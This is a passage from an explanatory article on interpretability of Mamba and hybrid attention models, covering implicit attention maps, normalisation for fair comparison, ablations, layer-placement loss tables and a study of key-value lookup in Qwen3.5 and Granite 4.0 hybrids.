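The convolution can move the brightest cell. If it averages each token with the one before it (and the first token with an empty position), the last row of the three-token example changes from 0.25, 0.5, 1 to 0.375, 0.75, 0.5. The largest weight in the whole layer is then on the previous token, not on the current one as the state alone would suggest.

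The gate multiplies each row by one number, so dividing the row by its maximum or its sum removes the gate's effect. The gate and the convolution also differ between channels, so the complete version of Bae and colleagues' Mamba would again have 4,096 matrices per layer, or about 53,000 in total.

Wolf and colleagues found more visible cells in the complete matrix than in the matrix for the state alone. They also used maps built on each matrix of a vision Mamba to separate objects from the background. Maps from the complete matrix classified 79.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 72.4% for the state alone. A version missing only the convolution scored 70.0%, so adding only some of the missing parts to the state can reduce accuracy. The complete matrix also did better in tests on two Mamba language models, but the gains were smaller in one of the two kinds of test.

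### Terms for a fair comparison

Bae and colleagues' models share their training data, tokenizer and test texts, so a cell represents the same two tokens in both maps. Because the models have 16 and 13 layers, it is better to compare layers by relative depth, which Ali and colleagues used, than by number. Matching heads by number is even less meaningful here than between two transformers.

Both models then need the same normalisation. A reasonable choice is to divide the absolute values in each row by their sum, print the original row totals alongside, and show the signs in a second map. The comparison should also cover the whole layer in both models, including the convolution and gate in Mamba and the value vectors and output matrix in the transformer.

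Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, compared vision models without having to choose a scale. They mapped how similar each image patch is to a summary token and checked the maps against masks of the real objects. They scored each map by AUC, which depends only on how well the map ranks object patches above background patches, so dividing the whole map by its maximum or its sum doesn't change the score. Softmax attention scored best, followed by Mamba and then a simpler form of linear attention. A text with a planted fact would allow a similar test for language models, because the location of the right answer is known.

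Even a fair visual comparison needs to be checked with an ablation. A researcher could blank every cell more than 32 tokens from the diagonal, one layer at a time, and measure the rise in loss. This also works for Mamba, because its implicit matrix can be computed and edited. If the transformer's early layers gather context from the whole text, blanking those cells should raise the loss more than it does in Mamba's early layers.

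### A transformer block in the first layer

Bae and colleagues used their maps to explain a result about hybrid models, which combine transformer and Mamba blocks. They trained hybrids with one transformer block among Mamba blocks and varied that block's position. The larger hybrids have 13 layers and the smaller ones 11.

| Model | Loss, 1B | Loss, 350M |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer only | 2.750 | 2.882 |
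| Mamba only | 2.758 | 2.880 |
| Hybrid, transformer block in layer 1 | 2.771 | 2.898 |
| In layer 2 | 2.754 | 2.879 |
| In layer 3 | 2.748 | 2.874 |
| In layer 4 | 2.742 | 2.869 |
| In the middle (layer 7 or 6) | 2.741 | 2.861 |
| Near the end (layer 12 or 11) | 2.746 | 2.866 |

The first layer is clearly the worst place for a transformer block. Hybrids with more transformer blocks gave the same result. At both sizes and all four ratios of transformer to Mamba blocks, a model with a transformer block in layer 1 had a higher loss than one that started with Mamba, by 0.008 to 0.037. A result this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

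Bae and colleagues overstate their results when they write that putting a transformer block first is always worse than using only one kind of block. This is true only of their hybrids with a single transformer block. With equal numbers of both kinds, the 1B hybrid that starts with a transformer block has a loss of 2.733, lower than that of either pure model.

They base their explanation on the near-uniform maps. A transformer block at the front of a hybrid attends as evenly as the early layers of the pure transformer do. They hypothesize that this even attention clashes with Mamba's preference for nearby tokens and disrupts the flow of information.

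The same results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the first layer needs something Mamba provides and attention does harm there only by replacing it. Another of their experiments suggests this. They built a 1B model with both attention heads and Mamba heads in every layer, including the first, and its loss was 2.712, well below that of any model in the table. Attention in the first layer therefore does little harm when Mamba is there too. In a 350M model of this kind that learned how much weight to give each part, Mamba received the most weight in the first layer, which fits both explanations.

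One could separate them by restricting the front transformer block to the last few tokens. If uniform attention causes the damage, the loss should recover.

### The same attention with opposite results

In newer hybrid models, an attention map may reveal little about the model's answer. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied two families of released models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, which combine a few softmax attention layers with many layers that keep a running state. For the running-state layers, Granite uses Mamba-2 and Qwen uses a related design called Gated DeltaNet. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word.

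In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ability to find the value appears abruptly at one softmax layer, which Zeng and colleagues call the reader. They set the outputs of blocks of three running-state layers to zero and measured the reader's attention to the correct pair.

| Block removed | Reader's attention to the right pair | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 100% |
| The first block | 0.06 | 1% |
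| The block just before the reader | 0.06 | 100% |

By this measure, the two removals disrupt the reader's attention equally, but only one stops the model from answering correctly. After the other, later softmax layers find the value instead, though the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative falls by about half. Smaller models are less able to compensate. Removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and to zero in the smallest Granite model.

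Zeng and colleagues then took the output of the block before the reader at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt with a question about a different word. The model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Inserting any other block's output had no effect. Further tests showed that the block before the reader mainly shapes the reader's query, not its keys. A heatmap of the reader shows the lookup but not the layers that determine what is looked up. A map of those layers' implicit attention would show where they take information from, but not that this information becomes a query.

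When Zeng and colleagues replaced the first block with a linear function that treats each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%, so this task doesn't need the block to mix tokens. But perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.6 to 44.7, so predicting that text does need the computation that the linear function leaves out.

Zeng and colleagues also compared the two families by replacing the block before the reader in the smallest Granite model with one from the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the block with no replacement and 28% when they silenced the part of the Qwen block that mixes tokens. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between maps that the blocks do the same job despite their different update rules. However, the task is artificial, and no single block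 could redirect the answer in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. They had to transplant five blocks together, which worked in 98% of cases, but removing all five left accuracy at 100%.
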